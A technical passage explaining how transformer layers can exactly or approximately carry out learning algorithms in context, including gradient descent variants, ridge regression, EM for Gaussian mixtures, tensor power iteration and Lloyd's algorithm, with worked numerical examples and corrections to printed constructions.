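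Because inputs enter the calculation only through inner products, the same layers can also fit curves. Von Oswald and colleagues put an MLP before the attention layers to replace each $x_j$ with a vector of features $m(x_j)$. The attention layers then run gradient descent on a model that is linear in those features, with $m(x_i)^\top m(x_j)$ as the score. Each step is still an exact gradient descent step for any features the MLP computes, but the attention layers do not adjust the features.

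### Preconditioned steps

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, deal with this by changing the score. In layer $\ell$ they use $x_i^\top A_\ell x_j$ in place of $x_i^\top x_j$. For a symmetric matrix $A_\ell$, the residual argument goes through as before, and the layer performs

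$$w \leftarrow w - A_\ell \nabla L(w)$$

exactly. Choosing $A_\ell = \eta I$ brings back the ordinary step.

Ahn and colleagues also worked out which matrix gives a single layer the lowest average error when the inputs are normal with covariance $\Sigma$, the true weights are standard normal and the labels have no noise. It has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$. Where $\Sigma$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the best matrix has

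$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_l \lambda_l} .$$

With many examples this approaches $1/\lambda_k$, which evens out the directions. With few examples the second term shortens the steps, because a small sample gives an unreliable gradient.

For 20 examples and two directions with variances 9 and 1, the formula gives step sizes of 0.101 and 0.645. If the sample has the same variances, one step leaves about 10 per cent of the error in the first direction and 35 per cent in the second. A single step size for both directions would have to stay below 2/9 to avoid increasing the error in the first, so it would leave at least 78 per cent of the error in the second.

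But this preconditioner is part of the network's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If the two variances are swapped in a new prompt, the step size of 0.645 is applied in the direction with variance 9, and the error in that direction grows almost fivefold. The layer still emulates its algorithm exactly, but the algorithm no longer suits the data.

The best matrix also depends on the architecture. The master's thesis *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) considers two layers that share one matrix, with two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best shared matrix is diagonal and only rescales the gradient, but with 15 or more it also rotates the gradient.

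Von Oswald and colleagues give a variant, which they call GD++, whose preconditioner comes from the prompt. They let the same attention head change the inputs as well as the labels:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i (x_i^\top x_j) = (I - \gamma XX^\top)\, x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This takes two changes to the matrices, an identity block in the upper left of $W_V$ and a factor $-\gamma$ in the matching part of $P$. The next layer computes its scores from the changed inputs, which amounts to multiplying the gradient by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)^2$. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ thereby becomes $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 1 and 4 turn into 0.81 and 1.44, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8 and gradient descent converges faster. The choice of $\gamma$ still has to suit the scale of the data. An eigenvalue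 of exactly 10 would become 0, and later layers could learn nothing in that direction.

### Starting from something other than zero

If the query token's label slot is empty, the initial prediction is zero. To start from other weights $w_0$, von Oswald and colleagues put $w_0^\top$ into the lower left of $W_V$ and write $-w_0^\top x_{\text{query}}$ into the query's label slot. The initial prediction must therefore be computed before the input reaches the transformer.

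Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) showed in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* how an MLP can do this, even one without a nonlinearity. Their attention layer writes two things into the query token. The label slot receives $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top \Gamma x$, where $x$ is the query's input and $\Gamma$ is a matrix of step sizes. The input slots receive $x - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top \Gamma x$. The MLP then multiplies the input slots by a fixed vector $\beta^\top$ and adds the label slot, which gives

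$$\beta^\top x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \beta^\top x_i)\, x_i^\top \Gamma x .$$

This is exactly the prediction after one preconditioned step from $\beta$. The MLP's weights contain the starting point, so training can set it.

A good starting point for gradient descent matters when tasks resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues assume that the tasks' true weight vectors scatter around a common mean $\beta^*$. They prove that the best single linear attention layer without an MLP has a higher average squared error than the best one with an MLP, by at least $\frac{2}{3(n+1)}$ times the variance of $\beta^{*\top} x$. They also trained six-layer versions of GPT-2 on tasks with a large common mean. The loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them.

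### Gradient descent and ridge regression from primitive operations

At about the same time as von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, writing the regression weights into the tokens. Their network is close to a real language model, with softmax attention, layer normalisation, a causal mask and separate tokens for inputs and labels. Its MLPs use the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

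The construction uses four operations, each of which takes one layer. One copies coordinates from an earlier token. The other three work within a token, multiplying two stored matrices, dividing by a stored number, or applying a fixed affine map. A chain of nine operations performs a gradient step on one example, with a penalty $\lambda|w|^2$ in the loss. It copies $x_i$ into the label's token, computes $w^\top x_i - y_i$, multiplies this error by $x_i$, and subtracts the result and the penalty term from $w$. It then passes the new $w$ on to the next token and multiplies it by the input there to make a prediction.

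Each step uses a single example, so one pass through the $n$ examples in the prompt takes a number of layers proportional to $n$. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues processes all the examples in one layer.

The same operations also give ridge regression, which is least squares with the penalty. Its solution has a closed form,

$$w = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

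but no single operation inverts a matrix. Akyürek and colleagues use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse when one example joins the sum. If $B$ is the current inverse, starting from $I/\lambda$, the update is

$$B \leftarrow B - \frac{B x_i x_i^\top B}{1 + x_i^\top B x_i} .$$

After all $n$ examples, $B$ is the inverse in the formula. In exact arithmetic, this algorithm ends at the ridge solution, with no step size to choose and no error from stopping early. It needs a wider transformer than gradient descent does, because the tokens have to store a $d \times d$ matrix rather than a few vectors of length $d$. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers can carry out one update, and they stack more layers for further updates.

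The algorithms are exact, but the network's arithmetic is approximate. For small numbers, the MLP multiplies through the relation

$$ab \approx \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big).$$

For $a = b = 1$ the right-hand side is 0.34, but the correct product is 1. Dividing both numbers by ten first and multiplying the result by 100 gives 0.988. Dividing by a larger number and rescaling to match reduces the error further, as far as numerical precision allows.

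### Other losses through sums of ReLUs

The residual trick depends on the squared loss. In logistic regression, which predicts labels of 0 or 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $s = w^\top x$ is $\sigma(s) - y$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The residual $y - w^\top x$ alone does not determine this derivative, so subtracting predictions from labels no longer works.

Bai and colleagues therefore store the current estimate $w$ in every token. They consider losses $\ell(w^\top x, y)$ whose derivative in the first argument is close to a sum of ReLUs:

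$$\partial_s \ell(s, y) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \max(a_m s + b_m y + d_m,\, 0).$$

Each term becomes one head of ReLU attention. Head $m$ forms the query $(a_m w, b_m, d_m)$ from the token it updates and the key $(x_j, y_j, 1)$ from each example. Their inner product is $a_m w^\top x_j + b_m y_j + d_m$, and the attention rule cuts it off at zero. With the value $-\eta c_m x_j$, written into the coordinates that hold $w$, the heads together add

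$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \max(a_m w^\top x_j + b_m y_j + d_m,\, 0)\Big)\, x_j ,$$

which is the gradient step with the approximate derivative. (A constant factor adjusts for the number of tokens.) One attention layer thus makes one step, and a final layer writes the prediction $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ into the label slot.

For the squared loss, two heads compute the step exactly, because $s - y = \max(s-y, 0) - \max(y-s, 0)$. Logistic regression needs an approximation, since a sum of ReLUs is piecewise linear and $\sigma$ is smooth. Joining the values of $\sigma$ at the integers from −4 to 4 with straight lines takes nine ReLUs and stays within about 0.012 of $\sigma$ on that range. A tenth ReLU supplies the label term. The general bound of Bai and colleagues is looser and allows the number of heads to grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

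If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2 divided by its largest curvature, a gradient step never moves two estimates further apart. This is the case $\beta = 1$ in the error formula for stacked blocks, so the error after $L$ steps is at most $L$ times the error of one step. Bai and colleagues also treat gradient descent on a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each step then takes two transformer layers, and because the loss is not convex, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

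The lasso is least squares with the penalty $\lambda \sum_k |w_k|$, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. The penalty has a corner at zero, so Bai and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, in which each ordinary gradient step is followed by a correction. The correction moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops there:

$$w_k \leftarrow \max(w_k - \eta\lambda, 0) - \max(-w_k - \eta\lambda, 0).$$

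An MLP computes this exactly, so the steps for ridge regression and the lasso are exact, and the only error comes from stopping after finitely many steps. Logistic regression has a second source of error because the derivative is approximated.

### Choosing between algorithms

One network can run several algorithms in parallel, using separate heads and coordinates. Bai and colleagues use this to select among the algorithms' results based on the prompt. In one construction, flags in the input mark each example as training or validation. The network runs ridge regression on the training examples with $K$ different penalties. Three more layers measure each result's error on the validation examples and output a mixture of the results whose error is close to the lowest.

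This helps when the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, because noisier data need a stronger penalty. For linear data with $K$ possible noise levels, Bai and colleagues prove that such a network's expected error exceeds the lowest possible by at most order $(\log K / n)^{1/3}$. The input includes the flags that split the data, so the network does not make the split itself.

A second construction chooses between logistic regression and least squares by checking, before any fitting, whether the labels are binary. It averages a function $\psi(y_i)$ that has narrow triangular peaks at 0 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Each peak takes three ReLUs, so one attention layer with six heads computes the average exactly. If the average is 1, all labels are 0 or 1, and the network outputs the logistic regression. For labels from a continuous distribution that is not concentrated near 0 and 1, it outputs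 least squares with high probability. Both regressions still carry the errors described above.

### What changes with softmax attention

Most of these constructions use linear or ReLU attention, but Akyürek and colleagues show that gradient descent is also possible in a standard softmax transformer. Their attention heads only look up tokens, and the MLPs do the arithmetic. A large constant in the attention scores puts nearly all of a head's attention on one chosen token. This construction can reach any accuracy that the number format allows, but it takes several layers per example.

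Whether one softmax layer can take a whole gradient step is a harder question. For small scores the softmax is nearly linear. If the scores are $\delta s_i$ with a small $\delta$, the weight on example $i$ is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(1 + \delta (s_i - \bar{s})\big),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the $s_i$. The 1 is unwanted, since it adds the plain average of the values whatever the query is. Von Oswald and colleagues remove it with a second head. In the simplest version, the second head has scores $-\delta s_i$ and the layer subtracts its output, which leaves weights proportional to $s_i - \bar{s}$.

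That still differs from linear attention by $\bar{s}$, which comes from the softmax's denominator. Von Oswald and colleagues assume that the value matrices can absorb the denominator as a constant. This assumption is reasonable when the inputs average to about zero, as in their experiments, but it fails badly in the two-example prompt above. The query's scores there are 3 and 6, with an average of 4.5, so the two heads compute $2 \times (-1.5) + 4 \times 1.5 = 3$, while linear attention gets 30. The first prediction at $x = 3$ would be 0.15 instead of 1.5. Adding a mirror image $(-x_i, -y_i)$ of every example would make the scores average to zero without changing the gradient, but it would double the number of tokens.

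The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues fit this analysis. A single softmax head trained on regression tasks could not match one gradient step, but two heads came much closer. When each head's score matrix is multiplied by the factor that the head applies to the labels, the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices almost cancel, and their sum is close to the diagonal matrix that a gradient step requires. Even so, the two heads had difficulty reaching the same loss as the gradient step. Adding layer normalisation to linear attention also worsened the match. Linear and ReLU attention can thus implement a gradient step exactly in each layer, whereas a softmax layer approximates one only under further conditions on its scores and inputs.

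## EM for Gaussian mixtures in two layers per iteration

The softmax's denominator makes gradient descent harder to implement, but EM needs the normalisation it provides. The E-step normalises over the components, and the M-step normalises over the data points. Chen and colleagues use one softmax attention layer for each step, so two layers perform one iteration. The transformer's MLPs compute logarithms and squares and clear coordinates for reuse.

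### One data point and one centre per token

Chen and colleagues put one data point and one centre into every token. Each data point appears once, but the $K$ centres repeat in order, so token $K+1$ has centre 1 again. A tag records $k(i)$, the component whose centre is in token $i$, as a vector with a 1 in position $k(i)$ and zeros elsewhere.

| Coordinates of token $i$ | How many | Before an iteration | Between its two layers |
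|---|---|---|---|
| Data point | $d_0$ | $x_i$ | $x_i$ |
| Logs of all mixture weights | $K_0$ | $\log \pi_1, \dots, \log \pi_K$ | 0 |
| One centre | $d_0$ | $\mu_{k(i)}$ | 0 |
| Squared length of that centre | 1 | its value | 0 |
| Responsibilities for $x_i$ | $K_0$ | 0 | $w_1(x_i), \dots, w_K(x_i)$ |
| Logs of the responsibilities | $K_0$ | 0 | their values |
| Mixture weights | $K_0$ | 0 | 0 |
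| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tag | $K_0$ | $e_{k(i)}$ | $e_{k(i)}$ |

Here $d_0$ and $K_0$ are the largest dimension and number of components that the network can handle. In smaller problems, the surplus coordinates are zero and add nothing to any inner product, and no token has the tag of an unused component. The same weights therefore work for every problem within these limits.

The centre in a token is unrelated to the data point beside it, so the token for a point in the left-hand cluster may hold the right-hand centre. The input includes the starting centres and mixture weights along with the data. The construction assumes no causal mask, because every token must be able to read every other.

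### The E-step layer

The E-step layer has one head. Token $i$ forms its query from the data point, the log weights and the constant, while token $j$ forms its key from its centre, its tag and the squared length:

$$q_i = \big(x_i,\ \log \pi,\ 1\big), \qquad k_j = \big(\mu_{k(j)},\ e_{k(j)},\ -\tfrac12 |\mu_{k(j)}|^2\big).$$

The tag picks one entry out of the vector of log weights, so the score is

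$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top \mu_{k(j)} + \log \pi_{k(j)} - \tfrac12 |\mu_{k(j)}|^2 .$$

This is the exponent in the responsibility formula. The value of token $j$ is its tag, which the head writes into the blank responsibility coordinates.

The softmax runs over $N$ tokens, but there are only $K$ different centres. Each centre has $N/K$ copies with equal scores, so each copy gets a fraction $K/N$ of the component's responsibility. These shares combine when the head adds up the tags, so token $i$ receives the vector $(w_1(x_i), \dots, w_K(x_i))$.

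This is why $N$ must be divisible by $K$. With five tokens and two components, centre 1 would have three copies and centre 2 only two. A point midway between two equally weighted centres would then get responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dropping the surplus data points, at most $K-1$ of them. The imbalance would hardly matter in a large sample. With 1,001 points, the responsibilities would be about 0.5005 and 0.4995.

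The key above differs from the one in the paper. Both the first version and the later revision print it with $-\mu_{k(j)}$ and $+\frac12|\mu_{k(j)}|^2$, which gives the score

$$\log \pi_k - x^\top \mu_k + \tfrac12 |\mu_k|^2 = \log \pi_k + \tfrac12 |x - \mu_k|^2 - \tfrac12 |x|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for all components and cancels, so this score grows with distance and favours the farther centre. With two clusters, the mistake could look like a harmless change of labels, because the two centres just swap. But with three equally weighted centres at −5, 0 and 5, no point is farthest from the middle one. The middle component's responsibility for any point is at most $e^{-12.5}$, about four millionths, so it loses practically all its weight in one step.

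Reversing the two signs in the key matrix fixes the layer without any drawback. The error analysis in the same appendix already uses the correct score, so the mistake is in how the matrices were written out and does not affect the theorem.

### Why the MLP takes logarithms and erases the old parameters

The M-step has to average the data with weights proportional to the responsibilities. Since the softmax exponentiates its scores, the scores must be the logarithms of the responsibilities. Using the responsibilities themselves would make the weights too even. In the four-point example, the second centre would then move from 1 to about 1.016, whereas EM moves it to 1.845.

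The MLP of the E-step layer approximates the $\log$ of each responsibility with a sum of ReLUs, because no attention head in this construction can take a logarithm. The constant 1 in the token supplies each ReLU's offset. If a component does not exist, its responsibility is zero and the logarithm is undefined. The MLP still outputs a number for that component, but no token has the tag needed to read it.

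The same MLP sets the old log weights, centre and squared length to zero, because attention adds its output to whatever a token already holds. If the old centre of 1 were still in place when the M-step wrote 1.845, the coordinate would end up at 2.845. Erasing a coordinate exactly takes only two ReLUs.

Between the two layers, no token contains a centre or mixture weight. The data and the responsibilities are enough to compute the new centres and weights.

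### The M-step layer

The M-step layer has two heads. The head for the centres uses the tag $e_{k(j)}$ of token $j$ as its query and the log responsibilities of token $i$ as the key. Their inner product is $\log w_{k(j)}(x_i)$. The value is the data point $x_i$, so token $j$ receives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp\big(\log w_{k(j)}(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp\big(\log w_{k(j)}(x_l)\big)}\, x_i = \frac{\sum_i w_{k(j)}(x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_i w_{k(j)}(x_i)} .$$

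This is the M-step's formula for the new centre. The softmax denominator is the component's total responsibility, so the head performs the division that distinguishes EM from gradient ascent with a fixed step size. Tokens with the same tag compute the same query, so their copies of the centre stay identical.

The head for the mixture weights has zero queries and keys, so all its scores are zero and it attends equally to all $N$ tokens. Each token's value is its vector of responsibilities. The head outputs the mean of these vectors, which is the new vector of mixture weights.

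The next E-step needs the logarithms of the mixture weights and the squared length of each centre. The second MLP approximates both with sums of ReLUs. It also clears the responsibilities, their logarithms and the mixture weights themselves. This restores the layout from the start of the iteration, so layers of the same design can perform the next iteration.

In the last iteration, the MLP leaves the plain mixture weights in the output. A linear read-out then averages the centre coordinates over all tokens with a given tag. The read-out depends on $K$ because it multiplies by $K/N$ to correct for the number of copies. Chen and colleagues therefore allow a different read-out for each number of components, while the layers stay the same.

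### The four-point example, layer by layer

The four-point example has $N = 4$ and $K = 2$, so each centre has two copies. Both mixture weights start at one half. In cells with two numbers, the first is for component 1 and the second is for component 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data point | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tag | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Centre at the start | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
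| Responsibilities after the E-step layer | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.119, 0.881 | 0.002, 0.998 |
| Their logarithms | −0.018, −4.018 | −0.127, −2.127 | −2.127, −0.127 | −6.002, −0.002 |
| Centre after the M-step layer | −1.370 | 1.845 | −1.370 | 1.845 |
| Squared length of the new centre | 1.876 | 3.403 | 1.876 | 3.403 |

Token 4 has the data point 3. Its score is $-3 - 0.693 - 0.5 = -4.193$ with tokens 1 and 3, which hold the centre −1, and $3 - 0.693 - 0.5 = 1.807$ with tokens 2 and 4, which hold the centre 1. The softmax gives tokens 1 and 3 a weight of 0.0012 each, and tokens 2 and 4 a weight of 0.4988 each. Adding the weights of tokens with equal tags gives 0.002 for the centre −1 and 0.998 for the centre 1.

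In the M-step layer, token 4 has tag 2, so it reads the second logarithm from every token: −4.018, −2.127, −0.127 and −0.002. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.009, 0.059, 0.437 and 0.495, which give a weighted mean of the data of 1.845. The uniform head averages the four responsibility vectors to get mixture weights of 0.496 and 0.504. The MLP stores their logarithms, −0.701 and −0.685, and the squared lengths.

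These values match those from calculating EM directly. Two more layers move the centres to −1.409 and 2.010 and the mixture weights to 0.515 and 0.485. The table uses exact logarithms and squares, whereas a real network of this kind would have some error because its MLPs only approximate them.

### Responsibilities in another kind of mixture

A softmax can also compute responsibilities in mixtures that aren't Gaussian. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies sequences in which each new symbol depends on a hidden choice among the previous $m$ symbols, made at random with unknown probabilities. The paper's three-layer, single-head transformer computes responsibilities for the $m$ positions, takes one step of mirror descent on the probabilities, and then predicts the next symbol.

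That network's task is narrower because it already has the table that gives the next symbol's distribution for each position. It estimates only the mixture weights, whereas the construction of Chen and colleagues also re-estimates the centres and can repeat the step.

### The error bound

The theorem of Chen and colleagues measures error by the worst component. For each component it takes the distance between the network's centre and the true one, and the relative error of the mixture weight, and it reports the largest of all these numbers. A transformer with $2(L+1)$ layers keeps this error, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random sample, below

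$$a\beta^L + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\big(E_{\text{sample}} + E_{\text{network}}\big).$$

The theorem places conditions on the sample, the separation and the starting centres. It also requires sufficiently accurate MLPs and starting mixture weights within half of their true values.

The bound $a$ on the error after the first iteration lies between one half and 1. It comes from an analysis of EM by Kwon and Caramanis (2020), who showed that with unlimited data one iteration brings every centre to within half a standard deviation of the truth. With two equal clusters at the smallest permitted separation, a starting centre may be off by as much as 6.7 standard deviations. At that separation, EM assigns nearly every point to the right cluster even from a poor start, so averaging the points assigned to each cluster gives a centre close to the true one.

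The $2(L+1)$ layers run $L+1$ iterations. The first brings the error below $a$, and each of the other $L$ multiplies the remaining error by at most $\beta$, apart from the error terms in the brackets. With $a = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, 22 layers reduce the $a\beta^L$ part of the bound to about 0.0009. $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller $\beta$ requires clusters that are farther apart.

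The sampling error is

$$E_{\text{sample}} = \frac{c}{(1-a)\,\pi_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{K d \log(C' N/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest mixture weight and $C'$ depends on the size of the problem. Up to the logarithm, four times as much data halves it. The factor $1/\pi_{\min}$ is there because a rare component contributes few points. More layers do not help with this term, since EM on a finite sample converges to an estimate and not to the true parameters.

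$E_{\text{network}}$ comes from the MLPs, since the attention steps are exact. In the first iteration, the log weights and squared lengths are supplied with the input, so the responsibilities and new mixture weights are also exact, and the approximate logarithm affects only the centres. From the second iteration on, the E-step also uses approximate scores. If the MLPs are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the responsibilities are then off by at most $6\varepsilon$.

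The published bound for the centres is much larger, of order $N(R_{\max} + d)\,\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ measures how far the centres extend. Chen and colleagues make it as small as the sampling error by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink like $N^{-3/2} d^{-1/2}$ and $L$ grow like $\log N$. The total error is then of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ up to logarithmic factors, the usual rate for estimating $d$ numbers from $N$ observations.

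The factor $N$ is an artefact of the proof, which bounds the error in each of the $N$ attention weights separately and adds the bounds. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every log responsibility changes each attention weight by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Because the weights sum to one, the centre moves by no more than $(e^{2\varepsilon} - 1)$ times the length of the longest data point, however many points there are. If the network's parameters stay fixed while the sample grows, the guarantee from the published bound would fail beyond some sample size, but the tighter estimate shows that the error hardly depends on $N$.

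### How wide the MLPs have to be

A bounded number of heads is enough, and the token width is of order $d_0 + K_0$. Only the hidden width of the MLPs depends on the required accuracy, and the theorem bounds it by order $K_0 R_{\max}(R_{\max} + d_0)/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

The $1/\varepsilon$ comes from approximating a curve with straight pieces, because each bend requires one ReLU. To approximate $\log x$ within $\varepsilon$ from $1/A$ to $A$, Chen and colleagues use a lemma that requires $\lceil 2\log A/\varepsilon \rceil + 1$ ReLUs. This corresponds to one bend each time the logarithm rises by $\varepsilon$, so halving the error roughly doubles the width. For responsibilities as small as one millionth and an error of 0.01, the formula gives 2,765 ReLUs.

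A careful design would need far fewer bends, because the gap between the logarithm's curve and a straight line joining two of its points is much smaller than the height difference between those points. Placing a bend each time the logarithm rises by 0.283 keeps the error at 0.01, and about 50 bends cover the range from one millionth to 1. The width still grows as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

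The construction needs enormous weights to approximate $\log x$ at tiny responsibilities, because the slope of the curve is $1/x$. When two equal clusters are 107 standard deviations apart, a point at one centre has a responsibility of about $10^{-2466}$ for the other component. The MLP would need a slope of about $10^{2466}$, while the largest number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is near $10^{308}$. The network as constructed therefore could not run in standard arithmetic on the problems the theorem covers. The theorem allows weights this large because it bounds only the logarithm of their size.

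This is easy to fix, because responsibilities that small have no visible effect on a mean. If the approximate logarithm levelled off for inputs below one billionth, the points of the distant cluster would shift the centre towards them by roughly a ten-millionth of a standard deviation. The network would still emulate EM closely, with weights of manageable size.

### Power iteration on a cubic tensor

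Chen and colleagues also have a result about spectral methods, which need no starting centres. These methods estimate a mixture's parameters from averages of products of the data's coordinates. For a mixture with unit variance, the average of $xx^\top$ minus the identity matrix approaches $\sum_k \pi_k \mu_k \mu_k^\top$ as the sample grows. Averages of products of three coordinates, with a similar correction, give a cubic tensor, a $d \times d \times d$ array whose entries approach $\sum_k \pi_k\, \mu_{ka}\, \mu_{kb}\, \mu_{kc}$.

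A change of coordinates, computed from the second-order average, turns the scaled centres $\sqrt{\pi_k}\,\mu_k$ into perpendicular unit vectors $u_k$. This works only if the centres are linearly independent, so there can be no more components than dimensions. In the new coordinates, power iteration takes a vector $v$ and repeatedly computes

$$v \leftarrow T(I, v, v) = \sum_{j,m} v_j v_m\, T_{:,j,m} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,(u_k^\top v)^2\, u_k ,$$

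where $T_{:,j,m}$ is the column of the tensor with second index $j$ and third index $m$. Each step squares the part of $v$ along every $u_k$, so the largest part soon dominates. Suppose that there are two components of equal weight and that $v = 0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$. The ratio of the two parts is 1.33 at first, then 1.78, 3.16, 9.99 and 99.8. After four steps $v$ points almost exactly along $u_1$, which reveals the direction of one centre.

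Chen and colleagues construct a ReLU-attention transformer that performs $L$ of these steps exactly in $2L$ layers. It has $d$ tokens, and token $j$ holds the columns $T_{:,j,m}$ for all $m$, a copy of $v$, a tag identifying $j$, and the constants 1 and $d$. The first layer of each step uses the tag to select $v_j$ from $v$ and writes $d\,v_j$ into the token. The factor $d$ makes up for attention's division by the number of tokens.

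In the second layer, head $m$ has the query $v_m$, the key $d\,v_j$ and the value $T_{:,j,m}$. Attention sums over the tokens $j$, and the layer sums over its heads $m$, so together they compute the double sum. Since ReLU attention would cut off negative products, each head needs a partner with the opposite sign to supply them. One further head subtracts the old $v$, which does the erasing that the EM construction leaves to its MLPs. (Its key should be 1. The printed key, $d$, would subtract $v$ not once but $d$ times.)

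This construction is exact and needs no large weights, but it requires a much larger transformer than EM does. Its token width is of order $d_0^2$, and its number of heads is of order $d_0$. In 128 dimensions, each token's share of the tensor alone is 16,384 numbers.

The standard algorithm also rescales $v$ to length 1 after every step, which the transformer does not do. Chen and colleagues explain that they have no lower bound on the length of $T(I,v,v)$, and an MLP can approximate division by a number only if that number stays away from zero. Leaving out the rescaling changes the length of $v$ but not its direction, because multiplying $v$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies $T(I,v,v)$ by $c^2$. In the example above, the larger part of $v$ grows to about 5 after four steps and passes five million after seven.

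Power iteration is also only the core of the spectral algorithm. The full method computes the second- and third-order averages from the data, finds the change of coordinates, and tries several random starting vectors. It then keeps the best result, subtracts that component from the tensor, and begins again for the next one. Chen and colleagues judged that implementing the full method directly in a transformer would be prohibitively complex. Their theorem assumes that the input already contains the tensor, and a single run finds at most one direction. To their knowledge, the result is the first guarantee that transformers can approximate high-order tensor operations, but it does not give a transformer that estimates a Gaussian mixture from data without starting centres.

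## What the token layout supplies and what the layers compute

The EM construction of Chen and colleagues takes starting centres and mixture weights as input, along with the data, so some of the estimation is done before the first layer runs. A construction for a closely related algorithm is given even more.

### Lloyd's algorithm with a complete clustering as input

Lloyd's algorithm is EM with hard assignments. Each data point belongs entirely to its nearest centre, and each centre then moves to the mean of its points. On the four points −2, −1, 1 and 3, with starting centres −1 and 1, one iteration moves the centres to −1.5 and 2, and further iterations change nothing.

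He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering*, construct a softmax transformer for this algorithm. Its input is

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_K & x_{K+1} & \cdots & x_N \\ \mu_1 & \cdots & \mu_K & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ z_1 & \cdots & z_K & z_{K+1} & \cdots & z_N \\ u_1 & \cdots & u_K & u_{K+1} & \cdots & u_N \\ 1 & \cdots & 1 & 1 & \cdots & 1 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

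The first $K$ tokens hold the starting centres $\mu_j$. The vector $z_i$ has a 1 in the position of the cluster to which $x_i$ initially belongs. The position vector $u_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ for the first $d$ tokens and is zero for the remaining tokens. The last rows are blank working space.

A procedure outside the network computes the initial clustering. It finds the $K$ directions in which the data vary most, projects the points onto them, and clusters the projections with k-means++, a method that picks well-spread initial centres at random. Every token therefore contains a cluster label for its data point before the first layer. The layers don't need the starting centres, because each iteration begins by computing new centres from the labels.

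The paper calls this averaging the E-step and the assignment of points to centres the M-step, which reverses the usual names. The averaging takes one layer. Token $j$ uses its position vector as the query and the labels as keys, with a factor of $2\log N$ in the score. Each point in cluster $j$ then gets $N^2$ times the weight of a point outside it, so the weighted mean is close to the cluster's mean.

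Tokens after the first $K$ have nothing to match and receive the mean of all the data. A second head subtracts that mean to set these tokens to zero, but it also subtracts it from the $K$ new centres. He and colleagues bound the resulting error by $1/N$, but this is the error in each of the $N$ attention weights, and together these errors shift each centre by the whole mean. With two equal-sized clusters around 100 and 110, the new centres would be about −5 and 5, and every point would join the second cluster. Subtracting the mean from each data point in an earlier layer fixes this and makes the second head unnecessary.

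To assign the points, the network copies each data point $K$ times into the blank rows and subtracts centre $j$ from copy $j$. It then computes the lengths of the differences, and a softmax over these $K$ distances picks the nearest centre. (The softmax needs negative distances. The paper prints positive ones, which would select the farthest centre.)

The softmax gives a nearly hard assignment only if one centre is clearly nearest. Suppose $N = 1000$, the scores are the negative distances times $\log N$, and a point lies 5.00 from one centre and 5.01 from another. Its new label is (0.517, 0.483) instead of (1, 0). A hard assignment jumps at a tie, but the layers are continuous, so the network can emulate Lloyd's algorithm only for data that stay away from the boundaries between clusters.

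### Why one iteration takes 3 + 3K layers

For $\tau$ iterations, the construction uses $\tau(3+3K)$ layers. With $M$ attention heads, its error is at most of order

$$\tau\, C^d \left( \sqrt{K}\, \max_j |\mu_j| \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{1}{N} \right)$$

for some constant $C$. Going from 100 heads to 10,000 reduces the first term to about a seventh. But each extra dimension multiplies the bound by $C$, and the number of heads must grow roughly $C^2$-fold to compensate. If $C$ were 2, ten more dimensions would require about a million times as many heads.

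The head and layer counts both come from how this network computes distances. It treats the length of a $d$-dimensional vector as an arbitrary smooth function and approximates it with many heads, which produces the factor $C^d$. For each cluster, it uses one layer to copy the positive parts of the data, another to copy the negative parts, and a third for the subtraction. A single MLP with $2d$ ReLUs could write all $K$ copies at once.

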